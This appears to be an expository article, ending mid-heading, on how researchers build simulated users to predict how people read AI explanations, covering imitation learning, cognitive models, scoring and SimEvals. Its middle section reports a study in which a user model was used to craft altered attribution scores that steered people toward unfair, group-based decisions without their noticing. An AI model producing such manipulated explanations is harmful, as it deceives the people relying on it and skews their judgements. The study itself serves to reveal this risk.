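# Simulating the users of AI explanations with cognitive models, imitation learning and machine theory of mind

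## Predicting how people use AI explanations: the task and three kinds of user model

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Whether an explanation helps depends on who reads it, so researchers test explanations in user studies, where volunteers work through a series of cases. A user model, or simulated user, is a program that stands in for those volunteers by predicting what a person would decide when given a case and, possibly, an explanation. Some user models learn to copy recorded human choices, some learn to predict what an unfamiliar person will do from a few observations of that person, and some explicitly represent the memory, attention and effort that go into a decision.

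One trial from *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) illustrates what such a program has to predict. Online volunteers saw the chemistry of a red wine: 0.58 grams per litre of acetic acid (which gives a vinegar taint), 53 milligrams per litre of sulphur dioxide, a pH of 3.4, 0.76 grams per litre of sulphates and 12% alcohol. A bar beside each value showed how far that value had pushed an AI system toward one of two labels, Type 1 or Type 2. The volunteers had to say which label the AI had given. The labels stood for low and high quality, but the experimenters used neutral names to keep those connotations out of the task. The volunteers had already practised on ten wines, seeing the AI's actual answer after each one, but they did not see its answers for the test wines.

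A response in the trial is correct if it matches the AI's label for the wine, even when the AI is wrong about whether the wine is good. The AI, a small neural network, labelled about 79% of wines correctly.

### Two simulation tasks and two kinds of bar

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, named this task forward simulation. A person receives an input and an explanation and must reproduce the AI's output, regardless of the true answer. If x is the five wine values, e is the explanation, f(x) is the AI's label and h(x, e) is the person's answer, the person succeeds when h(x, e) = f(x).

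Their companion task, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known output. The person sees the wine, the explanation and the AI's label, and must say what change to the wine would change the label. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), the team behind the wine trial, asked volunteers to do this with sliders by choosing one attribute and moving it as little as possible. If x′ is the edited wine, the edit works when f(x′) ≠ f(x). Random guessing gets half the forward answers right because there are only two labels, whereas a counterfactual answer involves choosing an attribute, a direction and an amount.

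"Counterfactual simulation" also refers to a rather different task, in which people predict the AI's output on an edited case that they are given. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the edited cases themselves because collecting people's own edits does not scale well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this version to language models. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question about the same passage, then predicts the new answer, first without an explanation and then with one. The improvement between the two predictions measures how much the explanation helped. In both studies, the predictors make no edits, so their scores are not comparable with scores from the slider task.

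The bars on the wine screen are a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a signed score for or against the AI's output. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for computing such scores. LIME fits a simple linear model to the AI's outputs on many variations of the case, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. The volunteers saw only bars, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the AI's label is Type 2 and the scores are +0.30 for alcohol, +0.15 for sulphates, +0.02 for sulphur dioxide, −0.05 for pH and −0.20 for vinegar taint. They sum to +0.22, which favours Type 2.

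In the wine experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues used "feature importance" to mean the scores with all negative values set to zero. Alcohol still stands out at 0.30, but pH and vinegar taint drop to zero, and the screen no longer shows which label the alcohol supports. Other papers use the term more loosely. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), it means how relevant an input is to a model's predictions.

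Signed attributions nearly reveal the AI's label, because people can add up the bars to get it without learning how the AI treats alcohol. Hase and Bansal had the same problem with LIME, whose display included the predicted output, so in their forward test they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. In the wine experiment, the bars remained visible for half of the test trials, so a user model has to allow for people who add up the bars as well as people who remember earlier wines.

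### Why researchers want simulated users

Even simple experiments with lay people take time, money and ethics approval, as Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out. Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid 335 people £9 each, only about £3,000 in all, and turned away another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Their study tested two explanation formats and a no-explanation control, on three datasets with five attributes each. A designer who wants to try nine attributes, or another attribution method, has to recruit again.

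Most papers on explainable AI don't include a human study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7%, reported some form of human study. They picked out candidates by searching for terms that suggest human involvement, which could miss some studies, so the true share may be a little higher, though still very small.

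This matters because explanations that look sound often do not help people. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 responses. LIME raised the students' accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points from a baseline near 71%. Explanations based on similar prototype cases raised their accuracy on edited inputs by about 9.5 points. Both estimates had wide margins of error, and the other methods showed no clear benefit. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

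Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly controlled the quality of the explanations. Their 200 participants learned to predict a simulated AI's labels for time series, helped by highlights that overlapped the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100% and fell no further at 55%, while the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Haag pooled 27 articles to study the quality of people's own decisions instead, and found that adding explanations to the AI's advice improved those decisions only slightly.

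So a measure of how faithfully an explanation reflects the AI leaves out much of what a designer needs to know. A user model that predicted people well would supply the rest inexpensively, before anyone paid for a study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) already reports forward-simulation experiments with both human users and language models in the same role.

### Three ways to build one

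Imitation learning trains a model on recorded human choices so that it makes the same choices in the same situations. For the wine experiment, the training data would be thousands of rows, each with five chemical values, five bar lengths and the label that a volunteer clicked. An ordinary classifier would be trained on the wine's true quality instead of the volunteer's answer, which may be wrong. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, or the splits of a decision tree, until the predicted clicks match the recorded ones. For the wine with 12% alcohol, the trained model might output a probability of 0.7 that a person will click Type 2. The simplest version outputs the same probability for everyone who sees that screen.

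Machine theory of mind trains a model on many individuals so that it can predict a new one from a few observations. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the human ability to represent other people's beliefs, desires and intentions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network built to acquire something similar from behaviour alone. In the wine trial, training over many volunteers would fix the network's weights, which hold general expectations about how people respond. The network would then receive a short record of one volunteer, perhaps the bars and the volunteer's clicks for six earlier wines, and summarise that person in a small set of numbers. It could therefore make different predictions for the same screen for a volunteer who had sided with the longest bar all six times and one who had gone by alcohol alone. It could also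 predict a belief, such as whether the volunteer thinks that alcohol favours Type 2. This would be a new setting for the method, since ToMnet's agents were artificial characters moving about a grid, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left the comparison with human judgements to future work.

A cognitive model computes the decision through mental processes that researchers specify in advance, sometimes after listening to people think aloud. In instance-based learning, the theory behind the CoAX model, people decide by recalling similar past cases. Each memory has an activation, a number for how easily it comes to mind, which falls with time and rises with use. For the wine trial, the model's input is the screen and the sequence of practice wines. It might attend only to alcohol and sulphates, retrieve two practice wines that were high in both, and output a high probability of Type 2 because the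 AI had labelled both of them Type 2. Researchers fit a few numbers for each volunteer, such as how many attributes the person attends to and how active a memory must be to be recalled.

Some cognitive models assume computational rationality, meaning that people choose the best strategy available given the time and effort it takes. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021), which uses the term "resource rationality", describes two advantages of this assumption. It can show that a mental shortcut that looks like a mere bias is a sensible way to save time and effort, and it yields predictions for situations that nobody has yet studied.

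Every kind of user model involves theory of mind at two levels. The volunteer looking at the wine screen models the AI, using the examples and bars to work out what it will output, and the simulator models the volunteer. Ho and Griffiths make a similar point about engineering in general, that a designer has to predict both what people will do and how they will interpret the system.

Errors can occur at either level. If the AI labels a wine Type 2 and the volunteer, having misremembered the practice wines, clicks Type 1, a good user model gives Type 1 a high probability. A program that reproduced the AI perfectly would get that trial wrong. A program can also have the same success rate as the person and still predict their answers poorly. If each matches the AI on 70% of wines and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on only 58% of wines (49% where both are right and 9%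 where both are wrong).

### Scoring the fit

Researchers therefore score a user model choice by choice. If the model gave probability p to the label the volunteer clicked, that choice adds −ln p to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), where ln is the natural logarithm. A confident correct prediction (p = 0.9) adds 0.11, an even guess (p = 0.5) adds 0.69, and a confident wrong prediction (p = 0.1) adds 2.30. The NLL is the sum over all choices, and lower is better.

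Extra adjustable parameters let a model fit accidents in the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for them:

BIC = k ln n + 2 × (total NLL)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of choices, and again lower is better. For example, one test block in the wine experiment has 18 yes-or-no choices. A fair coin has no fitted parameters, so k = 0. It gives every choice a probability of 0.5, for a total NLL of 12.48 and a BIC of 24.95. A model with three fitted parameters starts with a penalty of 3 × ln 18 = 8.67. If it gives each actual choice a probability of 0.7, its total NLL is 6.42 and its BIC is 8.67 + 12.84, or about 21.5, which is better than the coin's. If the probability is only 0.6, its BIC is about 27.1, which is worse than the coin's even though its NLL of 9.19 is still lower.

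The break-even probability for this three-parameter model is about 0.64. Over 40 choices, the number each volunteer made per task in *Rules or Weights?*, it drops to about 0.57 because the penalty grows more slowly with n than the evidence does.

A single confident but wrong prediction can outweigh many good ones. If the 0.7 model gives a probability of 0.01 to just one of the eighteen labels that the volunteer clicked, its BIC rises from 21.5 to 30.0, which is much worse than the coin's. One safeguard is to mix a small chance of a random click into every prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fixed this chance at 5% in *Rules or Weights?*.

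Published figures also use different scales. The CoAX results give NLL as a mean per choice, so random guessing between two options scores 0.69 however long the session is, while *Rules or Weights?* gives totals over 40 trials. Chance level also depends on the number of options. In the slider task, a volunteer picks one of six attributes, so a program that picks at random gives each a probability of one sixth. Over 40 trials, its total NLL is 71.67 and its BIC is 143.34.

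### Four uses of a user model

How much a user model's score shows depends on which choices it was calculated from. The least demanding use of a user model is to fit a known user. Researchers tune the model to one volunteer's 18 clicks and then measure how well it accounts for those same clicks. BIC's penalty for extra parameters partly makes up for the lack of fresh data. A good score shows that the model can describe this person's choices, which a lookup table of their answers could also do.

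To test whether a model can predict a new user's actions, researchers have to exclude some volunteers from the fitting. Predicting what these volunteers will do from the screen alone requires knowledge of what people typically do. If the model is also given a volunteer's first six clicks, it has to infer quickly and accurately how that particular person behaves.

A designer who hopes to save on a user study mostly wants to predict how people will behave with a new explanation. The designer may have records of people reading signed bars and want to know what similar people would do with unsigned bars or a decision tree. Testing a user model on held-out volunteers does not show whether it can predict this if everyone in the data read the same kind of explanation. Ho and Griffiths want a model of human decisions to be accurate in a given context and to generalise to other contexts, and they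 observe that theories of decision-making have historically tended to gain one by sacrificing the other.

Explaining why users err is a different task from predicting their errors. Suppose the AI labelled the wine Type 2 and the volunteer clicked Type 1. The volunteer may have forgotten the relevant practice wines, read the bar lengths as chemical values, or given up on the bars. A designer would respond to each of these differently, with more practice, a clearer tutorial or another format, but a prediction that the volunteer will probably click Type 1 doesn't identify which one happened. Correct answers can also mislead. In the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Claims about people's reasons need evidence beyond their choices, such as think-aloud transcripts,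 response times, or a change to the explanation that removes the error when real users try it.

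## A model trained on people's decisions with AI advice

A user model that has learned how people respond to explanations should be able to predict what they will do when an explanation changes. Li and Yin (2024) tested this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, using a model built by imitation learning. They used the model to design new explanations that should push people toward chosen answers, then showed those explanations to volunteers.

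The volunteers had a different task from the people in the wine trial. They saw the AI's recommendation f(x) and a feature attribution e, and had to judge the case x themselves. They could follow the AI or overrule it, and researchers call the tendency to follow it reliance. The user model has to predict the volunteer's decision h(x, f(x), e). A volunteer's decision is correct when it matches the truth about the case, whatever the AI recommended.

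### What the network learned from

Li and Yin set four yes-or-no tasks. In the first, volunteers read seven facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the second, they read eight facts about a defendant and judged whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they checked short texts for bias, and in the fourth, for toxic content. The AI systems were right on 76%, 62%, 79% and 86% of cases respectively.

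The 272 volunteers (78, 80, 72 and 42 across the four tasks) first practised on five cases without the AI and saw the right answer after each. They then each decided 15 cases with the AI's recommendation and explanation, which gave 4,080 recorded decisions, only 630 of them about toxicity.

Some volunteers saw LIME scores, some saw SHAP scores, and others saw scores that Li and Yin had altered at random by hiding or exaggerating some features' contributions. This variation is useful because genuine scores depend on the case. If a long bar for working hours appears only when someone works long hours, the data cannot show whether volunteers reacted to the bar or to the hours.

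The user model is a two-layer neural network. Li and Yin took the design partly from SimEvals, which trains a learner on the task instead of on people's decisions. The network's inputs are the facts of the case, the AI's recommendation, the attribution scores, and each fact multiplied by its score. The products allow for the possibility that a long bar draws attention to the fact beside it. For the text tasks, the language model BERT first converts the text into numbers.

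The network's inputs do not include the answer that a volunteer would have given without the AI, so it can pick up people's opinions only through the facts of the case. If people tend to assume that long hours mean a high income, training will raise the predicted chance that a volunteer answers "high income" whenever the person in the case works long hours. The inputs also leave out who the volunteer is and how many cases they have already seen, so the network always makes the same prediction for a given screen.

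Training adjusts the network's weights w to minimise the NLL of the recorded decisions:

NLL(w) = −Σ ln p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ, f(xᵢ), eᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the volunteer's answer. Li and Yin tested the network by five-fold cross-validation, predicting each fifth of the data with a network fitted to the other four fifths. It correctly predicted 74% of the decisions about income, 79% about reoffending, 65% about bias and 76% about toxicity.

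These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. If volunteers accepted the AI's recommendation on 75% of the income cases, a program that ignored the explanation and always predicted acceptance would beat the network. Li and Yin report neither the acceptance rate nor the NLL. They also do not say whether each volunteer's 15 decisions stayed together in one fold.

### Using the model to change explanations

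The steering experiments give better evidence that the network learned something about explanations. Li and Yin chose a target answer for each case and used a program to search for attribution scores that would maximise the network's predicted probability of that answer. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the search favoured scores whose sum still supported it. They then recruited another 1,189 people, of whom 603 saw ordinary SHAP or LIME scores, 310 saw scores altered for a harmful purpose and 276 saw scores altered for a helpful one.

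The harmful targets depended on group membership. In the income task, for example, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positives (such as low earners judged to be high earners) and in false negatives. The altered scores led to significantly more unfairness than SHAP and LIME did, in false positives for the income and reoffending tasks and in false negatives for the bias detection task. In the toxicity task, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

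For the helpful version, Li and Yin used as the target a best estimate of the right answer, obtained by statistically combining people's independent judgements with the AI's recommendation. The altered scores significantly raised the accuracy of people's decisions about income, reoffending and bias. They made no significant difference for toxicity, where people with ordinary explanations already got more than 80% right. Li and Yin plot the averages and report significance levels, but do not give the size of the gains in numbers.

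Volunteers also rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, trust and three other qualities. The ratings did not differ significantly between altered and ordinary scores, and Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal. This evidence is indirect, because the rating questions did not cover whether something was wrong with the bars, and each volunteer saw only one kind of explanation and could not compare the two. Hase and Bansal also found that ratings poorly predicted how much an explanation helped.

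The steering results show that the network captured a real effect of the bars on people's answers, and that this effect carried over to bars that nobody in the training data had seen. If the network had learned only that people tend to follow the AI, it would have made the same predictions for any set of bars, and the search would have had no basis for choosing among them. The new bars were still signed scores on the same four tasks, so the test was much easier than predicting responses to a new explanation format. It also tested mainly the direction of the effect. Li and Yin did not check whether people gave an answer 80% of the time when the network assigned it a probability of 0.8, or whether a crude rule, such as shrinking the bars whenever the AI is probably wrong, would have worked as well.

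The experiments reveal little about how people reached their decisions. A volunteer might have taken a small total as a sign that the AI was unsure, looked only at the longest bar, or rejected the advice because one bar contradicted common sense. Any of these habits could produce the observed shifts, and the network can use the resulting patterns to predict decisions without representing the habits themselves.

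### Why copied behaviour can drift

Li and Yin's method is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that treats each recorded choice as a separate example. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the most widely used way to imitate from a fixed set of recordings. Its best-known weakness is that errors can compound when one action affects the next situation. If a driving model trained this way drifts slightly toward the kerb, its view of the road is missing from the recordings, so it steers worse and drifts further.

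Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 2% of steps in familiar situations and, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong. Over 20 steps it will make 3.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.4 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Over 40 steps the figures are 12.8 and 0.8. While the error rate is small, the number of mistakes in this worst case grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

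One remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. This worked for steering a car in a racing game. It is harder to apply to a simulated user, because the situation includes the user's past. A volunteer would have to respond as if the simulated user's earlier cases and answers were their own.

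Foster and colleagues proved that training on NLL can avoid the quadratic growth when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one rule throughout. When the expert's choices are partly random, as people's are, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Their main results also assume that the model can represent the true behaviour. Rohatgi and Block (2025) removed that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that, with this kind of step-by-step training, the learned model's error relative to the best available model can grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Their finding is relevant to user models because a small network is unlikely to be able to represent a person's exact decision rule.

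### Users who learn from trial to trial

Compounding errors did not affect Li and Yin's results, because a wrong prediction on one case did not change which case came next. Errors can compound when a program simulates a whole session and feeds its own answers back in. For example, if users choose on each trial whether to consult the AI, a simulated user that wrongly gives up on it at trial 5 gets no evidence of its later successes, and may stay away for the rest of the session while the real person returns. Supplying the real person's history at every step prevents errors from building up, but it requires a real person to do the task first.

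A more immediate problem is that Li and Yin's network is given no history. How much this matters depends on how people learn. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people decided whether to use an AI's answers, in three tasks of ten trials each. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the reported belief did not change.

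Biswas and colleagues compared the reports with Bayes's rule, the standard for how far evidence should shift a belief. Someone who starts at 70%, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier observations, should drop to 7/11, or about 64%, after seeing the AI fail once. On average, people moved about half as far as the rule prescribes (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949. Biswas and colleagues treat this second figure as descriptive because it leaves out unchanged reports, which may reflect rounding or hide a small change in belief.

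Because of this pattern, a network trained to predict the average change would simulate a user who takes a half-sized step after every trial, which few people do. A network without history would be right about the many trials on which nothing changes, but it would miss the larger shifts, which tend to follow outcomes that contradict what the person expected.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a later model with a limited form of memory. In its experiment, people judged someone's income or whether someone would reoffend, while a language model commented several times on the case. The user model starts with a hidden state, a set of numbers that depends on the case and the AI's recommendation. It updates this state after each comment and each time the person reports agreeing or disagreeing, then predicts the person's decision. With training data from 45 people, it correctly predicted 74%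 of decisions about income, and with data from 40 people, it correctly predicted 71% of those about reoffending. But the state resets with every case, so the model cannot represent someone who gradually comes to trust the AI over many cases.

### Inferring reliance from a person's unaided ability

When people who see the AI's advice from the start agree with it, they may have followed it or reached the same answer alone. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a cognitive model to tell these cases apart. It estimates the person's own judgement, which Li and Yin's network leaves out.

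Sixty volunteers sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear or truck. They had AI help on three quarters of the trials, and after every trial they saw the right answer. From the unaided trials, Tejeda and colleagues estimated the probability θ that a given person would classify a given image correctly:

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = s·a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the image's difficulty, and s is how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. On aided trials, the model assumes that people first reach an answer of their own, keep it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is therefore

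θ + (1 − θ)·α

Suppose people would get 60% of some images right alone and 90% right with correct advice from the AI. They then agree with the AI on 90% of the images, but α is only 0.75, because they would have given most of those answers without the advice. The model lets α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy.

Tejeda and colleagues checked the inferred values in a second experiment, in which 75 people answered alone before seeing the advice, so that every switch was visible. In both experiments, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. The model reproduced the main trends in held-out trials, although it somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped.

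Unlike anything in Li and Yin's network, α refers to an event that another experiment can observe. In practice, however, α is a table of switching rates that records when people defer but not why, and it does not involve feature attributions. The table also stays fixed for all 256 trials, although people received feedback that could have led them to change their approach. Tejeda and colleagues leave that learning process to future work. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) falls between the two approaches, modeling AI assistance as a change in the weights that people give to different pieces of information. Its framework predicted decisions better than several baselines and is easier to interpret than a black-box network.

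### Different kinds of decision-maker

Tejeda and colleagues estimated a separate table for each person, but everyone in their model follows the same procedure. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) treats recorded decisions as a mixture of several types of decision-maker. Each type forms its own judgement of the case, combines its confidence with the AI's, and compares the expected payoffs of accepting and rejecting the advice. The types differ in their own judgements, how heavily they weigh a wrong decision, and how strongly a difference in payoffs affects their choice. The model with the best BIC had two types for predicting diabetes and income, and three for loan default. In the diabetes data, the type that weighed wrong decisions more heavily made up 74% of the mixture.

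Lu and colleagues compared the mixture with four standard machine-learning methods, including logistic regression and a neural network, on a random fifth of the decisions. The table shows the best of the four methods' results on each measure.

| Task | NLL, mixture | NLL, best standard method | Accuracy, mixture | Accuracy, best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.491 | 0.515 | 63.2% | 64.6% |
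| Diabetes | 0.413 | 0.446 | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Income | 0.656 | 0.704 | 80.5% | 82.6% |

The mixture has better NLL in every case but better accuracy only for diabetes, so its advantage is mostly that its probabilities are more sensible. If the NLLs are means per decision, as their size suggests, giving every decision a probability of 50% would score 0.69. All four standard methods did worse than that on income, even though one of them predicted 82.6% of decisions correctly, so they must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong predictions.

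Lu and colleagues' method can also infer people's unaided judgements without collecting any for training. On unaided answers from earlier pilot studies, its inferences were nearly as accurate as those of a model trained on such answers, and more accurate when the pilot data were scarce. The types are less useful for recognising an individual. To predict a new decision, the method chooses a blend of types based on training cases with similar facts and advice. It ignores what the new user has done before, so it is not a form of machine theory of mind.

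### How predictable reliance is now

Across these studies, the main models correctly predict between 63% and about 80% of individual decisions, with no clear improvement from 2024 to 2025. The tasks and interfaces differ too much to rank the models.

Personal details are unlikely to improve the model's predictions much. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that reliance on advice was not significantly related to age, gender, education or employment, and was only weakly related to how often people used generative AI (r = 0.16). Asking people about their trust helps more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425), but explained only 18% of the variation.

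Designers also need to know which advice people will follow. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) expresses the accuracy of an advised person as

p_H·p_A + p_H(1 − p_A)(1 − F) + (1 − p_H)·p_A·R

where p_H and p_A are the accuracies of the person alone and the AI. R is the chance that a person who is wrong accepts correct advice, and F is the chance that a person who is right accepts wrong advice. Take a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time. With R = 0.6 and F = 0.4, the person's final accuracy is 76.5%. A display that raises both R and F by 0.2 brings it only to 77.5%, while one that raises R alone brings it to 81%.

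In the preregistered experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), different presentations of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Real displays may often have this effect. If a user model predicts only the overall rate of agreement, such a display could look like an improvement.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether language models could replace behavioural data from people. It used open models released in 2024, which lack the training on human choices that Centaur has and are well behind today's best systems. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on strongly worded answers 83% to 90% of the time and on weakly worded ones 6%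 to 15% of the time. The most accurate language model in the main comparison missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by 4.6.

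## SimEvals: a learner trained on the task instead of on people

Li and Yin's network needed hundreds of recorded decisions for each task before it could predict anything, and a designer with an untested explanation has no such records. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed SimEvals (simulated evaluations), a method that uses no human data. It trains an ordinary machine-learning model, the learner, to predict the correct answer, rather than a person's answer, from the information a study participant would see. The learner's accuracy on new cases measures how much useful information the explanation carries. A designer can compare many explanations this way and take only the most promising to a user study.

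### From data to score

The designer first chooses a dataset, a type of AI to explain, and a rule that gives the correct answer to each question. In forward simulation with census records, for example, the AI is a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the correct answer is the AI's output f(x).

The next step turns each record into a row of training data. If the AI labels someone a high earner, the row contains the facts x about that person, the LIME scores e for those facts, and the answer "high". A small neural network then trains on 16 to 1,000 such rows. Chen and colleagues compare this step to the practice phase of a user study.

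Finally, the learner predicts f(x) for records it has not seen, and its score is the share it gets right. Another learner goes through the same steps without the LIME scores. After training on 1,000 rows, the learner with LIME matched the AI on 100% of new records and the learner without it on 88.7%.

Part of that gap arose because the learner could read LIME's own estimate of the AI's output from the display. Given only the LIME weights, the learner was 96.3% accurate after 1,000 rows. After 16 rows it was 86.3% accurate, compared with 82.3% for the learner without explanations, a difference within the margin of error.

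### Three tasks, with people for comparison

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. For forward simulation, they compared the learner with the students in Hase and Bansal's earlier study. For the other two, they ran their own studies on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each study had 80 participants, 20 for each explanation or baseline. Participants practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

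In the counterfactual task, people saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and judged whether the AI would give a longer piece a higher price. Every item had its own pricing function and AI, so neither people nor the learner could memorise where prices rise.

LIME suits this question better than SHAP. Suppose an AI prices items at 30 − (length − 12)², and lengths are spread evenly from 7 to 17. An item of length 13 costs 29, while the average price is about 21.7, so SHAP gives length a score of about +7.3. Yet a longer item would cost less, because the price peaks at length 12. LIME fits a line near the item, and its slope of about −2 correctly shows that the price falls as length increases.

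In the data-bug task, people had to say whether an AI's training data contained a systematic error. Chen and colleagues created the error by overwriting the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38. The learner did poorly when it saw only a few explanations at once. With SHAP, it scored 63.2% from a single case and 99.8% from 100 cases, so the researchers showed people scatter plots that summarised the explanations for 1,000 cases.

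The comparison also included Anchors and a generalised additive model (GAM). Anchors lists a few conditions under which the AI's output will almost certainly stay the same. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so those contributions serve as its explanation. The learner's results in the table come from its largest training set or, for data bugs, from 1,000 cases per question.

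| Task | Explanation | Learner's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
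| | None (AI's prediction only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Chen and colleagues claim only that where the learner did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar significant gap. They warn that small differences may not carry over to people, and that the learner's accuracy does not predict people's accuracy. The table supports the second warning, since with the best explanation for each task the learner was always at or near 100%, while people ranged from 67% to 82%. The averages also don't show that many of the people who used LIME in the furniture task learned how to use the scores, while others did not.

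The two new studies, where people and the learner answered the same kind of question, provide the strongest support. The forward-simulation match is less close than it appears, because the learner saw an explanation of every test case and Hase and Bansal's students did not in their forward test. The human accuracies in the table also combine forward simulation with a counterfactual test.

### Information in an explanation and a person's use of it

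If a designer added twenty irrelevant bars to the wine screen, a learner with enough training data would give them almost no weight, but a volunteer might never find the five that matter. High learner accuracy therefore shows only that the answer can be extracted from the screen, and people may still misread it. Low accuracy suggests more strongly that an explanation won't help people, because they are unlikely to find an answer that the screen doesn't contain, so SimEvals can be used to weed out uninformative explanations.

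In a pilot for the furniture study, the instructions said that a positive score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which is the mistake that SHAP can lead to in the example above. Chen and colleagues then shortened the instructions so that people would learn from feedback. The learner isn't given the instructions, so its score would have been the same with either wording.

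If people misread one explanation more than another, the learner can rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose people get 75% right with explanation A and 65% with explanation B, which is rich but confusing. If the learner beats them by 10 points on A and 25 on B, it scores 85% and 90% and puts B first. The learner ranks the explanations correctly if its advantage over people differs between them by less than people's accuracies do, so large differences in human accuracy are easier to reproduce than small ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) derives a similar condition for language models that stand in for people.

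There is also a puzzle about what the learner's score measures. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how everything on the screen relates to the right answer. If R is the best average score that this reasoner can achieve, then

R(x, f(x), e) = R(x, f(x))

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal learner, because it was computed from the case and the AI's output. The census learner gained from LIME because it was far from ideal and had at most 1,000 examples. Its score measured how easily a particular learner could extract the answer from limited data. In the furniture task, however, each item had its own AI, so an explanation could supply facts about that AI that the item's measurements and price did not.

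The results also depend on the choice of learner. In the furniture task, the neural network reached 94.5% accuracy with LIME after 16 examples. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with boosted decision trees, accuracy was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A designer who trained the trees on only 16 examples would have rejected LIME, the explanation that helped people most.

Rejecting an explanation can also be a mistake when people have knowledge that the learner lacks. Guo and colleagues point out that a notice that an AI is often unreliable gives little information about any one case, but may prompt people to make better use of what they already know. In an experiment they reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights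 contain nothing useful to a learner, but they may lead people to read more carefully.

Guo and colleagues propose measuring what people can do unaided before testing any explanation on them. They reanalysed experiments on judging the sentiment of product reviews and found that the explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed in their own judgements. The measured effects on accuracy were correspondingly small, between −2 and +1 percentage points. This check needs some human data, but far less than a study of every candidate explanation.

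### A check against fraud analysts

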